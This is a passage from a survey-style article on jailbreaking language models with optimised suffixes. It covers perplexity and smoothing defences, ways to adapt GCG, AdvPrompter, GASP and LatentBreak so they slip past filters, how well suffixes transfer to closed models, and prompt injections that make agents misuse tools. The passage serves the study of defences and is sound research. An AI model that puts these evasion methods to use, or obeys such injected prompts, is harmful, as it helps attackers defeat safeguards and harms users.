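The protection also has drawbacks for ordinary users, because ten copies require ten answers and the altered text is harder to understand. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavourable, since the changes can make ordinary requests unintelligible, and instead proposes rewording the copies while keeping their meaning.

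### Filters against readable jailbreaks

A jailbreak in ordinary prose has neither high perplexity nor a fragile string of tokens, so defenses that rely on either can miss it. The 23 prompts that Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed were an early sign of this problem. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same weakness in a perplexity filter against prompt injections.

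In August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, published a larger audit. They collected 100 readable jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and Discord, and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The attackers made no attempt to adapt to the defences. The table gives the average success rate across the six models:

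| Defence | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3 |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2 |
| Deleting text from the end and checking what remains | 13.2 |
| Masking words and having the model fill them in | 10.7 |
| Rewording the prompt | 16.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5 |

No defence helped much. Deleting a tenth or even half of the prompt didn't change the success rate, because these jailbreaks have no separate string at the end to remove. Models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Without a defence, four models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56.

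SmoothLLM appeared to make Phi-4 less safe, with the attack success rate rising from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the character changes preserve the request's meaning but make it look less like those the model learned to refuse. This is plausible, but much of the rise could be noise. A perplexity filter can only block prompts, so it shouldn't make attacks more successful, yet Gemma 4's success rate rose from 0% to 5% in the run with the filter. Phi-4's fell from 24% to 11% in the same run.

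Pratap and colleagues scored 600 conversations using windows of ten tokens and five thresholds, and none was flagged for its perplexity. Of the resulting 3,000 records, 346 were successful jailbreaks, which correspond to about 70 separate conversations because each conversation was scored five times. The filter stopped 803 records, all under a separate rule based on token ratios.

The audit included no GCG suffixes, so it doesn't contradict the earlier evidence that filters catch them. The audit's readable jailbreaks had perplexity in or below the range of ordinary messages, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also have blocked most harmless traffic.

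## Can the attack be made to look natural, and what does that cost?

An attacker who expects a perplexity filter can include the filter's test in the search for a suffix. Jain and colleagues had little success with this in 2023 and blamed the search methods of the time. Boreiko and colleagues later adapted newer attacks in the same way, and these kept most of their success even on models with more safety training. But the suffixes that passed the filter were still gibberish. Producing text that a person could read takes a different kind of search, which has had more mixed results.

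### A filter made of word pairs

Boreiko and colleagues judged how natural a text is by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code. The counts give a probability for each token after the one before it:

P(next token | current token) = count of the pair / count of the current token

They added one to every pair's count, so a pair that never occurs in the collection has a tiny probability instead of zero.

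The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven pairs of adjacent tokens, and its perplexity is the geometric mean of their values of 1/P. The filter rejects the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds 38,276. This limit is high because one token is a poor guide to the next, even in ordinary prose.

A window can pass the filter with some very rare pairs if most of its other pairs are common. Suppose a window has seven pairs, five with a probability of one in a thousand each and two with a probability of one in a hundred million each. It scores about 27,000 and passes. With four of the more common pairs and three of the rare ones, it scores about 139,000 and fails.

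Boreiko and colleagues set the filter's limit so that 99.9% of windows from ordinary text would pass, and about the same share of prompts in a separate collection of instructions passed. If a large service received ten million honest requests, a 0.1% failure rate would still produce 10,000 false alarms.

The 99.9% figure also applies mainly to English. When the researchers translated their 300 test requests, the filter rejected 29.0% of them in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English. It rejected only 1.0% in Russian and none in Chinese. The researchers call the rates relatively low for most of the grammatically simpler languages, but no company could offer a chatbot in France that rejected over a third of its users' requests.

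They used counts instead of a neural model's perplexity for several reasons. The score means the same thing whichever model is under attack, and a researcher can look up exactly which pair made it high. Looking up a count also takes little compute, and a neural filter is itself vulnerable to adversarial text.

Their remaining reason is that searching against a neural filter means running another model on every candidate, so an attack may fail only because the researchers ran out of computing power. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, their best attack succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% with either kind of filter, but the search against the neural filter took about 4.5 times as much computation. They conclude that a neural filter creates a false sense of security. That seems right for an attacker with a few graphics cards, who would hardly notice the extra computation, although it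 could deter someone with less equipment.

### Old attacks under the new filter

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models with up to 13 billion parameters, using 300 requests from HarmBench. Every model had a system prompt with instructions to behave safely. An automatic judge scored the replies and matched human labels on 92% of a sample of 2,000.

GCG worked as before, with a separate suffix for each request. The other four attacks use no gradients:

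- Random search makes random changes to a suffix and keeps those that make the wanted first token of the reply more likely. It also wraps the request and the suffix in a long template that a person wrote.
- AutoDAN starts from handwritten jailbreaks and breeds variations on them, combining the most successful and having a language model reword them.
- BEAST grows a suffix one token at a time. It samples each token from the model's own predictions of what comes next, which keeps the text fairly fluent, and carries forward the 15 most promising versions.
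- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, see how the target replies, and try again.

To adapt the attacks, the researchers made each search discard candidates that failed the filter. The table gives average success rates in percent:

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 1 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | 22 | 16 | 19 |
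| PAIR | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The filter stopped nearly all the suffixes from GCG and random search (middle column), which supports the usual objection to suffixes. But when the search took the filter into account (last column), GCG's success rate fell by four percentage points and random search's by seven, and both attacks still did better than those designed to produce fluent text.

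The losses were larger than average on Llama-2-7B, where the filter cut the success rate of adapted GCG from 36% to 24% and that of adapted random search from 82% to 63%. With a stricter filter that only 95% of ordinary text would pass, random search had difficulty exceeding 25% on that model. But such a filter would also reject about one legitimate request in 20.

Random search was by far the strongest attack, with or without the filter, so an attacker evidently doesn't need gradients to find a suffix that works. This doesn't show that random changes are a better way to search, because GCG had no template. A good part of the 82% may therefore be due to the template. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) found that the template made prompts from the same random-search method 19 to 29 times as long as the plain requests. Boreiko and colleagues think attacks that depend on a published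 template have limited value, since developers are likely to train newer models to resist it.

PAIR's 13% is also weak evidence about readable jailbreaks in general. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, wrote the jailbreaks and had three rounds to improve them. A stronger model would probably do better.

The adapted suffixes passed the filter but remained unreadable. For random search on Llama-2-7B, the median pair-count perplexity fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the limit, and nothing in the search favored going lower. The example Boreiko and colleagues print is a string of mostly common English words and bits of code in a nonsensical order.

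These suffixes still had very high perplexity under Llama 2. The median fell from 784,487 to 56,338, but the researchers' own neural filter had a limit of 5,000, so most suffixes adapted to the pair counts would probably fail it. A search aimed at the neural filter did as well against that filter as the pair-count search did against the pair-count filter. An attacker therefore has to know which filter is in use, or satisfy several at once.

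### Rewarding fluent text

A search can also aim for natural text from the start, by adding a second term to the loss. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, write it roughly like this:

loss = −log p(wanted reply | request + suffix) − λ · log p(suffix | request)

The first term is much the same as GCG's. The second is large when a language model assigns the suffix a low probability as a continuation of the request. The number λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Raising it gives smoother text but leaves the search less free to find a suffix that works.

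Jain and colleagues had added a similar penalty to GCG. *COLD-Attack* (2024) also changes the search. Like GBDA, it uses the gradient to adjust a score for every vocabulary token at each position, and it adds random noise to each step. It then converts the scores into words with guidance from a language model. Without that guidance, the text is typically not fluent.

*Logit-Gap Steering* considers only the 30 to 99 tokens to which the target model already assigns a fairly high probability at that point. It looks for combinations that close the gap between the model's scores for its most likely refusal and its most likely agreement. Finding eight suffixes this way takes about two minutes on one data-centre graphics card, compared with about five hours for one universal GCG suffix.

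The paper tested these suffixes on 13 models, counting a request as a success if any of its eight suffixes worked. A perplexity filter with a limit of 1,000 for the whole prompt lowered the success rate only from 76.9% to 76.0%. The same filter lowered GCG's success rate, also with eight suffixes, from 64.7% to 1.0%.

But eight strings of random characters succeeded 54.4% of the time, and 52.7% with the filter. Every suffix in the experiment, including the random ones, ended with the first words of an agreeing reply, and those words apparently accounted for much of the success. With one suffix per request, the fluent, GCG and random versions all averaged about 31%. The search helps mainly on models that resist the random strings. On the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the eight fluent suffixes succeeded 37.9% of the time, compared with under 5% for either the GCG or the random suffixes.

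### Training a model to write suffixes

The search by Paulus and colleagues is half of a method for training a language model, AdvPrompter, to write a suffix for any request. Training alternates between two steps. First, AdvPrompter generates candidate next tokens, and the search keeps the sequences with the lowest loss. Then the researchers fine-tune AdvPrompter on the resulting suffixes so that its next candidates are better. Training takes 16 hours or more on two data-centre graphics cards, but afterwards AdvPrompter writes a new suffix in one or two seconds.

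The table gives the success rates, in percent, of AdvPrompter and universal GCG suffixes on AdvBench requests not used in training. "Head start" means AdvPrompter had first learned from suffixes made for another model.

| Target and attack | One try | Ten tries | Perplexity of suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter | 33.4 | 87.5 | 12 |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 36.7 | 82.7 | 91,473 |
| Llama 2, AdvPrompter | 1.0 | 7.7 | 87 |
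| Llama 2, AdvPrompter with head start | 12.5 | 46.1 | 159 |
| Llama 2, GCG | 1.0 | 2.1 | 106,375 |

Making the text readable barely reduced the attack's success rate on Vicuna. On Llama 2, AdvPrompter beats GCG, but GCG's 2.1% success rate is hard to reconcile with the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for a universal suffix on new requests to the same model. Because GCG's result is so weak, the comparison provides little evidence about which attack is better.

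How much an attack must sacrifice to stay fluent seems to depend on how well the target model resists. AdvPrompter's suffixes were less natural on Llama 2, the harder model to attack, even though Paulus and colleagues had raised λ by half for it. The same thing happened in their tests of another attack, also called AutoDAN but unrelated to the one above, which uses gradients to build readable suffixes token by token. The perplexity of its universal suffixes rose from 76 on Vicuna to 374 on Llama 2.

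Readable suffixes can also change what the request means, a problem that gibberish suffixes mostly avoid. Paulus and colleagues describe a request for lessons in cyberbullying to which AdvPrompter added that the reader should be aware of bullying phrases. The target model gave advice on preventing bullying, and the check for refusal phrases counted this as a success. When the researchers switched to StrongREJECT, a scoring method in which GPT-4 grades the reply against the original request, success rates fell by 10% to 15% for all the attacks.

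AdvPrompter's training needs the target's token probabilities, which many services don't reveal. *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) doesn't need them. The researchers first train a model to write suffixes, using 11,763 examples that an uncensored model wrote in imitation of well-known handmade jailbreaks. For each new request, the trained model writes 20 to 25 suffixes. A statistical model predicts which are most promising, so the attacker needs to send only a few to the target, and a judge model scores the replies. The researchers then fine-tune the suffix-writing model toward the suffixes that worked best.

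The measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. Within ten tries on Llama-3.1-8B, GASP succeeded 68% of the time according to its own judge, 31% according to StrongREJECT and 20% according to the phrase check. The 68% figure is the least convincing, because the search was looking for replies that GASP's judge would count as harmful. With one try, the rate was between 6% and 11% under all three.

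Basani and Zhang also attacked commercial models directly, and report success within ten tries on 47% of requests to GPT-4o and 59% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The attacks cost $2.31 and $4.41 respectively. Both models are well behind the current ones, but the experiment shows that a black-box search for readable suffixes can cost only a few dollars.

### Changing the words of the request

LatentBreak, by Mura and colleagues, replaces words in the request instead of adding a suffix. For each word, it tries up to 20 substitutes from GPT-4o-mini. It accepts a substitute that moves the target model's activations closer to their average on harmless prompts, provided GPT-4o-mini also rates the request's meaning as unchanged. The rewritten request is usually only 6% to 33% longer than the original.

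They tested the attack against a filter that checks every window of ten tokens for high perplexity under a version of Llama 3. The table shows success rates in percent before and after filtering, for three of their 13 models:

| Target | No attack | LatentBreak | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 34.0 | 74.8 → 66.7 | 89.9 → 0 | 66.0 → 18.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 43.4 | 87.4 → 83.7 | 79.3 → 0 | 56.6 → 18.9 |
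| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 10.7 → 8.2 | 32.7 → 0 | 6.9 → 3.1 |

LatentBreak clearly remains effective under this filter. GCG's 0% success rates are weaker evidence, because Mura and colleagues ran it without adapting it to the filter, and Boreiko and colleagues had shown that adapting it makes a large difference. Synonym substitution also has little success on models that resist, at 10.7% on both Llama 2 and GPT-OSS-20B before any filtering.

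PAIR lost more than half its successes, which is surprising because a language model wrote every word of its prompts. Mura and colleagues explain that these prompts are over five times as long as the original requests, so they have more chances to contain one odd stretch. PAIR had lost nothing under the filter by Boreiko and colleagues, which had a more lenient limit. Mura and colleagues set their limit so that three of 600 harmless prompts (0.5%) failed. Because so few prompts determined the limit, the exact losses could easily have been different.

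### Do people find the text natural?

Researchers usually judge whether a jailbreak looks natural by measuring its perplexity instead of asking people. *One Leak Away* (2025), for example, counts a jailbreak as natural if its perplexity is below 150, and explicitly uses this threshold as a substitute for human judgment.

Basani and Zhang showed 20 prompts to 52 participants, mostly university students. Five prompts came from each of GASP, AdvPrompter, GCG and the AutoDAN that evolves handwritten jailbreaks, and the participants didn't know which method had produced each prompt. GASP's prompts received 79% of the votes for most readable and AdvPrompter's 16%. About 10% picked GASP's as suspicious, the lowest share of the four.

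This shows that GASP's prompts read better than those of its rivals, but not that a moderator would take them for ordinary messages, because the survey included no ordinary messages for comparison. Basani and Zhang also say that participants saw no harmful or offensive content. In a real attack, the request is likely to be the most suspicious part of a readable prompt. One of LatentBreak's published examples changes a few words in a request for a letter urging a teenager to take drugs, and anyone who reads the new version can still see what the attacker wants.

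### Is it still the same attack?

A GCG suffix depends on particular tokens, so rewording the prompt usually stops it from working. A handwritten jailbreak should still work after rewording because it relies on its meaning. Rewording the readable attacks can therefore show which ones depend on their exact tokens and which on their meaning.

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports that COLD-Attack's success rate falls to 4% when a paraphraser rewords the prompt, and to 1% under SmoothLLM's random character changes. Its suffixes look like sentences, but these defenses stop them as easily as they stop GCG's. The paper's own attack produces short, ordinary phrases, averaging 3.16 tokens, that mostly keep working after a paraphrase that preserves their meaning. By this test, COLD-Attack still depends on exact tokens even though its text is readable, while the newer method automatically finds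 ordinary jailbreaks.

AdvPrompter and GASP look closer to the second kind. Paulus and colleagues say that their suffixes mimic human-written ones, for example by presenting a request as material for a lecture, which a person could think of without a computer. GASP was initially trained on imitations of handmade jailbreaks. But the boundary isn't sharp, because Ben-Tov and colleagues found that handwritten jailbreaks also hijack attention, though less strongly than GCG does. *Human-Readable Adversarial Prompts* (2024) deliberately crosses that boundary by training AdvPrompter to turn nonsense suffixes made for 14 models into readable equivalents. This translation replaces the tokens the original relied on, so even if the readable version works, it may work for a different reason.

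Gradients matter less as the text becomes more natural. COLD-Attack needs them, and LatentBreak needs the target model's activations. AdvPrompter, BEAST and logit-gap steering use only token probabilities or scores, while GASP and PAIR use only the model's replies. Paulus and colleagues argue that gradients aren't crucial for finding readable suffixes, because requiring the text to make sense rules out so many tokens that a program can test the rest.

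So an attacker can make suffixes look natural, but the more natural they look, the less the attacker gains over someone typing a jailbreak by hand, who writes natural text without extra effort. Prompts built on ordinary persuasion techniques have an average perplexity of 23.62 in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025), and those written by a diffusion language model in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) have about the same perplexity as ordinary chat messages. Automation adds speed and variety. A program that writes a new jailbreak every second or two can try ten on each request, and a list of known attack strings won't contain them.

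A naturally worded suffix also does not disguise a harmful reply. When *Logit-Gap Steering* used Llama Guard 3 to check the models' replies, the success rate of its fluent suffixes fell from 76.9% to 17.5%, and GCG's fell from 64.7% to 8.5%. Llama Guard blocked a similar share of replies for both kinds of suffix. With the perplexity filter also on, GCG succeeded at most 1.0% of the time and the fluent suffixes about 17%.

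## Do suffixes found on open models work on closed ones?

Most of the practical risk from suffixes depends on transfer, meaning whether a suffix found on one model also works on another. Someone who has a model's weights can get around its refusals in easier ways than using a suffix. A customer of a closed model has fewer options and usually can't run GCG on it directly, so a suffix that transferred from an open model would be valuable to them.

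A suffix can easily fail on a new model because the model may split the text into different tokens from the ones the search chose, and it will usually have a different chat template and system prompt.

### The 2023 test

Zou and colleagues nevertheless found a good deal of transfer. They made three suffixes, each optimised on the same number of requests, 25. Two came from separate runs on two sizes of Vicuna, and the third from a run that added two sizes of Guanaco. They also joined the three into one long suffix. They then tried all four on 388 other requests to two OpenAI models, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2. The table gives success rates in percent:

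| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| From Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of the four | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the last row, a request counts as a success if at least one of the four suffixes worked on it. The paper's text gives slightly different figures (87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4), and its introduction gives success rates of "up to 84%" on the two models.

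PaLM-2's rates are not comparable with the others. Zou and colleagues sampled one reply per suffix from the OpenAI and Claude models, but eight per prompt from PaLM-2, and counted a success if any of the eight was harmful. PaLM-2's 66.0% success rate therefore reflects up to 32 tries per request.

Trying several suffixes on each request helped less on GPT-4 than their separate success rates would suggest. If the three suffixes with published rates had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on about 65% of requests. Even with a fourth suffix, the actual figure was 46.9%, so the suffixes must have tended to work on the same requests. Joining the suffixes into one string helped greatly on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long string and replied with a request for clarification.

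When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, and nearly all the requests then worked. The researchers did not test the reworded requests without suffixes, so it is unclear how much the suffixes contributed.

The attack's low success rate on Claude-2 may not be due to the model alone. Anthropic's chat website appeared to screen messages before the model saw them, and many got no reply. Screening also stops an attacker, but it makes a failed attack on a commercial service weak evidence about the model behind it. Later attempts to repeat the experiment may also fail because Zou and colleagues told the companies about the attack before publishing, and they expected the printed examples to stop working.

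### Longer searches and shared training data

A longer search did not always produce a suffix that transferred better. In the run on Vicuna and Guanaco, the success rate on closed models rose during the first half of the 500 steps, while the loss was dropping quickly. In the second half, the loss levelled off and the success rate began to fall. Zou and colleagues suggest that the search was overfitting, starting to exploit details that only the source models share.

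An attacker can't tell from the loss when to stop optimizing. They could test suffixes from different stages on the closed model, but each test sends another suspicious message to the company that runs it. Zou and colleagues chose the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps, so stopping earlier might have led to higher rates than those in the table.

They also suggest why the rate on GPT-3.5 was so high. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies, so it is in some sense a distilled version of GPT-3.5, meaning a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. Research on image classifiers had already shown that attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. If this explains the result, the lower rates on GPT-4 and Claude-2 might be due more to the choice of source model than to better safety training.

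Zou and colleagues proposed testing this by distilling other closed models and attacking the copies. In the one such result they report, suffixes optimised on LLaMA models tuned on Claude's outputs transferred better than suffixes from their other sources. But that result is an average over several closed models, so it doesn't show that the suffixes worked especially well on Claude.

### A wider test on open models

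In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy made the strongest challenge to the 2023 results. They studied 13 open models, so they could inspect the weights and templates, and nobody could patch the models during the experiment. They made three suffixes for each combination of Vicuna and Guanaco that Zou and colleagues had used, and three for Vicuna-7B alone.

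Their scoring was stricter. They used Llama Guard to judge whether the replies were harmful, instead of checking for refusal phrases. They also subtracted the success rate without a suffix, so that a model which already complied with 12% of requests would not make the attack look effective. If the suffix lowered the rate, they recorded a gain of zero. But the test favored the attack in one way, because it used the same 25 requests as the search.

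The average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B. The average included no negative numbers, so none of the suffixes raised the success rate on these models. All three had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Some suffixes did transfer to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, which had no preference training. But the suffixes also failed to transfer to OpenChat-3.5-7B, another model without it, so preference training doesn't explain every failure.

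Meade and colleagues then ran the search on the preference-trained models. Suffixes made for Llama-2-7B did not reliably work on Llama-2-13B, a model in the same family, or the other way round. Many of the suffixes barely worked even on the models they were made for, which weakens this evidence about transfer. Those made for Llama-2-13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three made for both Llama models together never got a harmful reply from either. The researchers stopped each search after 24 hours, which they think is more computation than an average attacker has.

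They also repeated some of the original experiments to check their code. On Llama-2-7B, with the same phrase check, the best of three new universal suffixes succeeded on 84.6% of the requests used in the search and 59.7% of new ones, compared with 88% and 84% in the original experiments. The three suffixes averaged only 50.0% and 38.0%. Success evidently depends heavily on luck, and a single published suffix may be unusually good.

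Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that most GCG runs don't find a suffix that transfers well, and that a suffix from one source doesn't work on most other models. They don't deny that some suffixes transfer to preference-trained models.

GPT-3.5 is an exception to the pattern Meade and colleagues found, since it had preference training too. Its connection with Vicuna could explain this, but another of their experiments counts against distillation as a full explanation. They made a copy of Llama-2-7B's chat version by training the base model on the chat model's answers. The copy refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the original but was much easier to attack. They tried suffixes from 21 models, including the copy, on other models. Even the best source other than the original chat model produced suffixes that almost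 never worked on it. Training the copy to imitate the original's answers was apparently not enough to make its suffixes work on the original. However, the experiment was not designed to test the distillation explanation, and it involves only one pair of models.

### Searching for suffixes that transfer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, attribute part of the poor transfer to GCG's loss, which rewards one exact opening. A model that has stopped refusing might begin its answer with different words or formatting. For example, Llama 3 tends to put the heading of a first step in bold after a blank line, while Llama 2 uses plain text. The search therefore has to change the source model's usual style as well as overcome its refusal, and the tokens that change the style don't help on a model with a different style.

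When Llama 3 answered harmless requests, its loss on the first ten tokens of its own responses was between 0.04 and 0.24. After a successful GCG search, its loss on the target opening was still well above that range, so the model was producing an opening it would not normally choose.

Their method makes two changes. The prompt tells the model in ordinary language how to begin, and the loss covers only the first few tokens of the opening. They optimised 100 adversarial tokens, placed as a prefix, on 20 requests to Llama-3-8B, then tested them on 200 requests. The table gives average success rates in percent over three runs:

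| Target | GCG | Guided method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (source) | 31.5 | 85.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 72.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.2 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4 | 5.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3 | 10.7 |

The average over the seven targets rose from 18.4% to 50.3%, but most of the increase came from models that were already fairly easy to attack. The readable instruction also accounted for most of the increase. The average was 44.8% with the instruction and the ordinary loss, but 14.1% with the shorter loss and no instruction, which was lower than GCG's.

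The 13.5% success rate on GPT-4 is barely higher than the 13.1% that Zou and colleagues got from an earlier version of the model just by asking it to open its answer affirmatively, with no optimised tokens. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different requests and scoring.

The improved search by Xu and colleagues also helped much more on one closed model than on others. They made one universal suffix on Vicuna-7B and tried it on four closed models. Compared with plain GCG, their method raised the success rate from 30% to 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only from 0% to 8% on GPT-4 Turbo, from 4% to 6% on Gemini 1.5 and from 0% to 4% on Gemini 2. The test requests included the 25 used in the search, which should have made success easier.

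Suffixes may also transfer better when they are made on a model that is harder to jailbreak. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 1B, the more resistant model, worked on Qwen2.5-3B more often than the reverse. Suffixes that pushed further against the refusal direction were more likely to transfer from Llama to Qwen. So few transferred from Qwen to Llama that the analysis found no significant pattern in that direction. Perhaps a suffix has to be stronger to jailbreak a resistant model, and the extra strength helps it work on other models. But Qwen was also the easier target, which could explain the asymmetry even if the suffixes were equally strong.

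Some papers use "transfer" in a sense that doesn't help against closed models. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a suffix from one model is only the starting point for a further search on the target. The first stage looks for a suffix that produces just the first token of agreement, and the second adapts it to the actual requests. Starting from a Mistral suffix raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 19.5% to 28.9% on new requests, with the same total number of steps. The second stage needs the target's gradients, so the method saves time for someone who already has the weights.

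### Models of 2025 and 2026

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 19 attacks on the same 100 harmful requests. They gave every attack of the same type an equal number of tries and counted a request as a success if any try worked. They also sent the plain requests the same number of times, which shows how often a model complies, or the judge makes a mistake, with no attack at all. The table gives success rates in percent on the three closed models:

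| Attack | Tries | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 15 | 56 | 7 | 5 |
| GCG | 15 | 99 | 15 | 2 |
| I-GCG | 15 | 74 | 8 | 2 |
| AmpleGCG (a model trained to write suffixes) | 15 | 98 | 16 | 5 |
| Adaptive | 15 | 100 | 9 | 44 |
| Plain request | 36 | 63 | 8 | 6 |
| SeqBreak (a readable template) | 36 | 100 | 98 | 60 |

GPT-3.5 was still very vulnerable to GCG. On GPT-4o, GCG succeeded eight percentage points more often than the plain request, and on Claude Sonnet 4 it did no better than the plain request. SeqBreak, which disguises the request inside a structured text, did far better than GCG on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. SeqBreak had more tries, but extra tries raised the plain request's success rate by only one percentage point.

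Adaptive's 44% on Claude Sonnet 4 looks like an exception. Luo and Han class it with the transferred attacks, but the name usually refers to the random-search attack from the previous section. That attack's handwritten template may therefore explain much of the result, especially since attacks that rely on a suffix alone reached at most 5%.

Luo and Han switched off reasoning, the intermediate text that many newer models write before they answer. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) included models that reason, but they studied prompt injections that make an AI agent misuse its tools, for example by sending a message the user never asked for. They used GCG to choose tokens to go before and after the planted instruction, discarding strings that would split into different tokens inside the full prompt.

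The strings were optimised on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested on seven others. They succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a string made for many tasks reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rates were much higher within the Qwen3 family, at roughly 25% to 36%. They were about 22% on the reasoning version of its 235-billion-parameter model, so reasoning alone doesn't stop these strings. The strings also appear to transfer better between models in the same family, in contrast to what Meade and colleagues found for Llama 2.

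In this setting, GCG worked only 24.1% of the time even on Qwen3-4B itself, which Hofer and colleagues attribute to an unstable search under a reasonable computing budget. A better search might produce strings that transfer more often. Attacking GPT-5 directly also had limited success. When another model wrote readable injections and improved them using GPT-5's responses, they worked about 5% of the time.

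Other kinds of optimised prompt do transfer to reasoning models. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) describes a search method, different from GCG, for attacking systems that generate several candidate replies and choose among them. Prompts that had succeeded on open models also worked to some extent on three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Prompts from Llama 3.1 8B transferred best on average. The paper suggests that models that are easy to attack yield weaker prompts, which is consistent with Ball and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Qwen.

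CyberScoop's summary of its September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes transfer in more alarming terms. It says the guest, Matt Fredrikson, discusses jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". Fredrikson is one of the researchers behind GCG and now also runs Gray Swan AI, a company that pays prizes for breaking AI systems. The summary doesn't specify whether the jailbreaks were unreadable suffixes or readable prompts, or when they were found. The phrase could refer to the 2023 results, which he helped produce, so it isn't evidence that suffixes transfer to the frontier models of 2026.

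## Do real attackers use optimised suffixes?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone using an optimised suffix to misuse a real AI service. The jailbreaks that people share online, and those that companies describe in their misuse reports, are mostly role-play, invented pretexts and other readable text.

### Evidence from phishing and from product tests

The slogan that real attackers don't compute gradients comes from research on older systems, mainly phishing detectors. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples.

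A security company then gave the researchers data from a phishing detector it was running. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at 100 others and found simple tricks that attackers have known for decades. Bullwinkel and colleagues summarise these tricks as cropping, masking and stretching logos.

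The sample could have missed an optimised attack because it came from pages that left the detector uncertain. It would not include a page optimised until the detector confidently passed it as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their conference talk by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Chatbots are also easier to optimise against than the systems in that research, because a chatbot's user sees every reply immediately and can download a similar model to practise on. Facebook's spam filter, one of the research's case studies, blocks large-scale attempts in its first layers and doesn't show its verdict at once, so a spammer learns little from each try. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives similar reasons why gradient attacks are impractical against software that detects network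 intruders, because outsiders have no access to the model and no ordinary way to query it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft call gradient-based attacks "often impractical or unnecessary". By October 2024, they had run more than 80 operations testing over 100 AI products. In one, a model usually refused harmful requests in typed text but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on a picture. In another, the testers chained several manually written prompt injections to make an application run a script that extracted private data.

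Experts imitating attackers ran these tests, so the results are better evidence of which methods work than of which ones criminals choose. Bullwinkel and colleagues do remark that handmade jailbreaks circulate more widely than suffixes, but they give no figures.

### What people share online

Several research groups have collected jailbreaks. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) gathered 448 from sites including Reddit, Discord and GitHub. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes one popular source, JailbreakChat, where people uploaded prompts and voted on whether they worked. The most popular prompt there on one day in June 2023 told ChatGPT that it was in a special developer mode.

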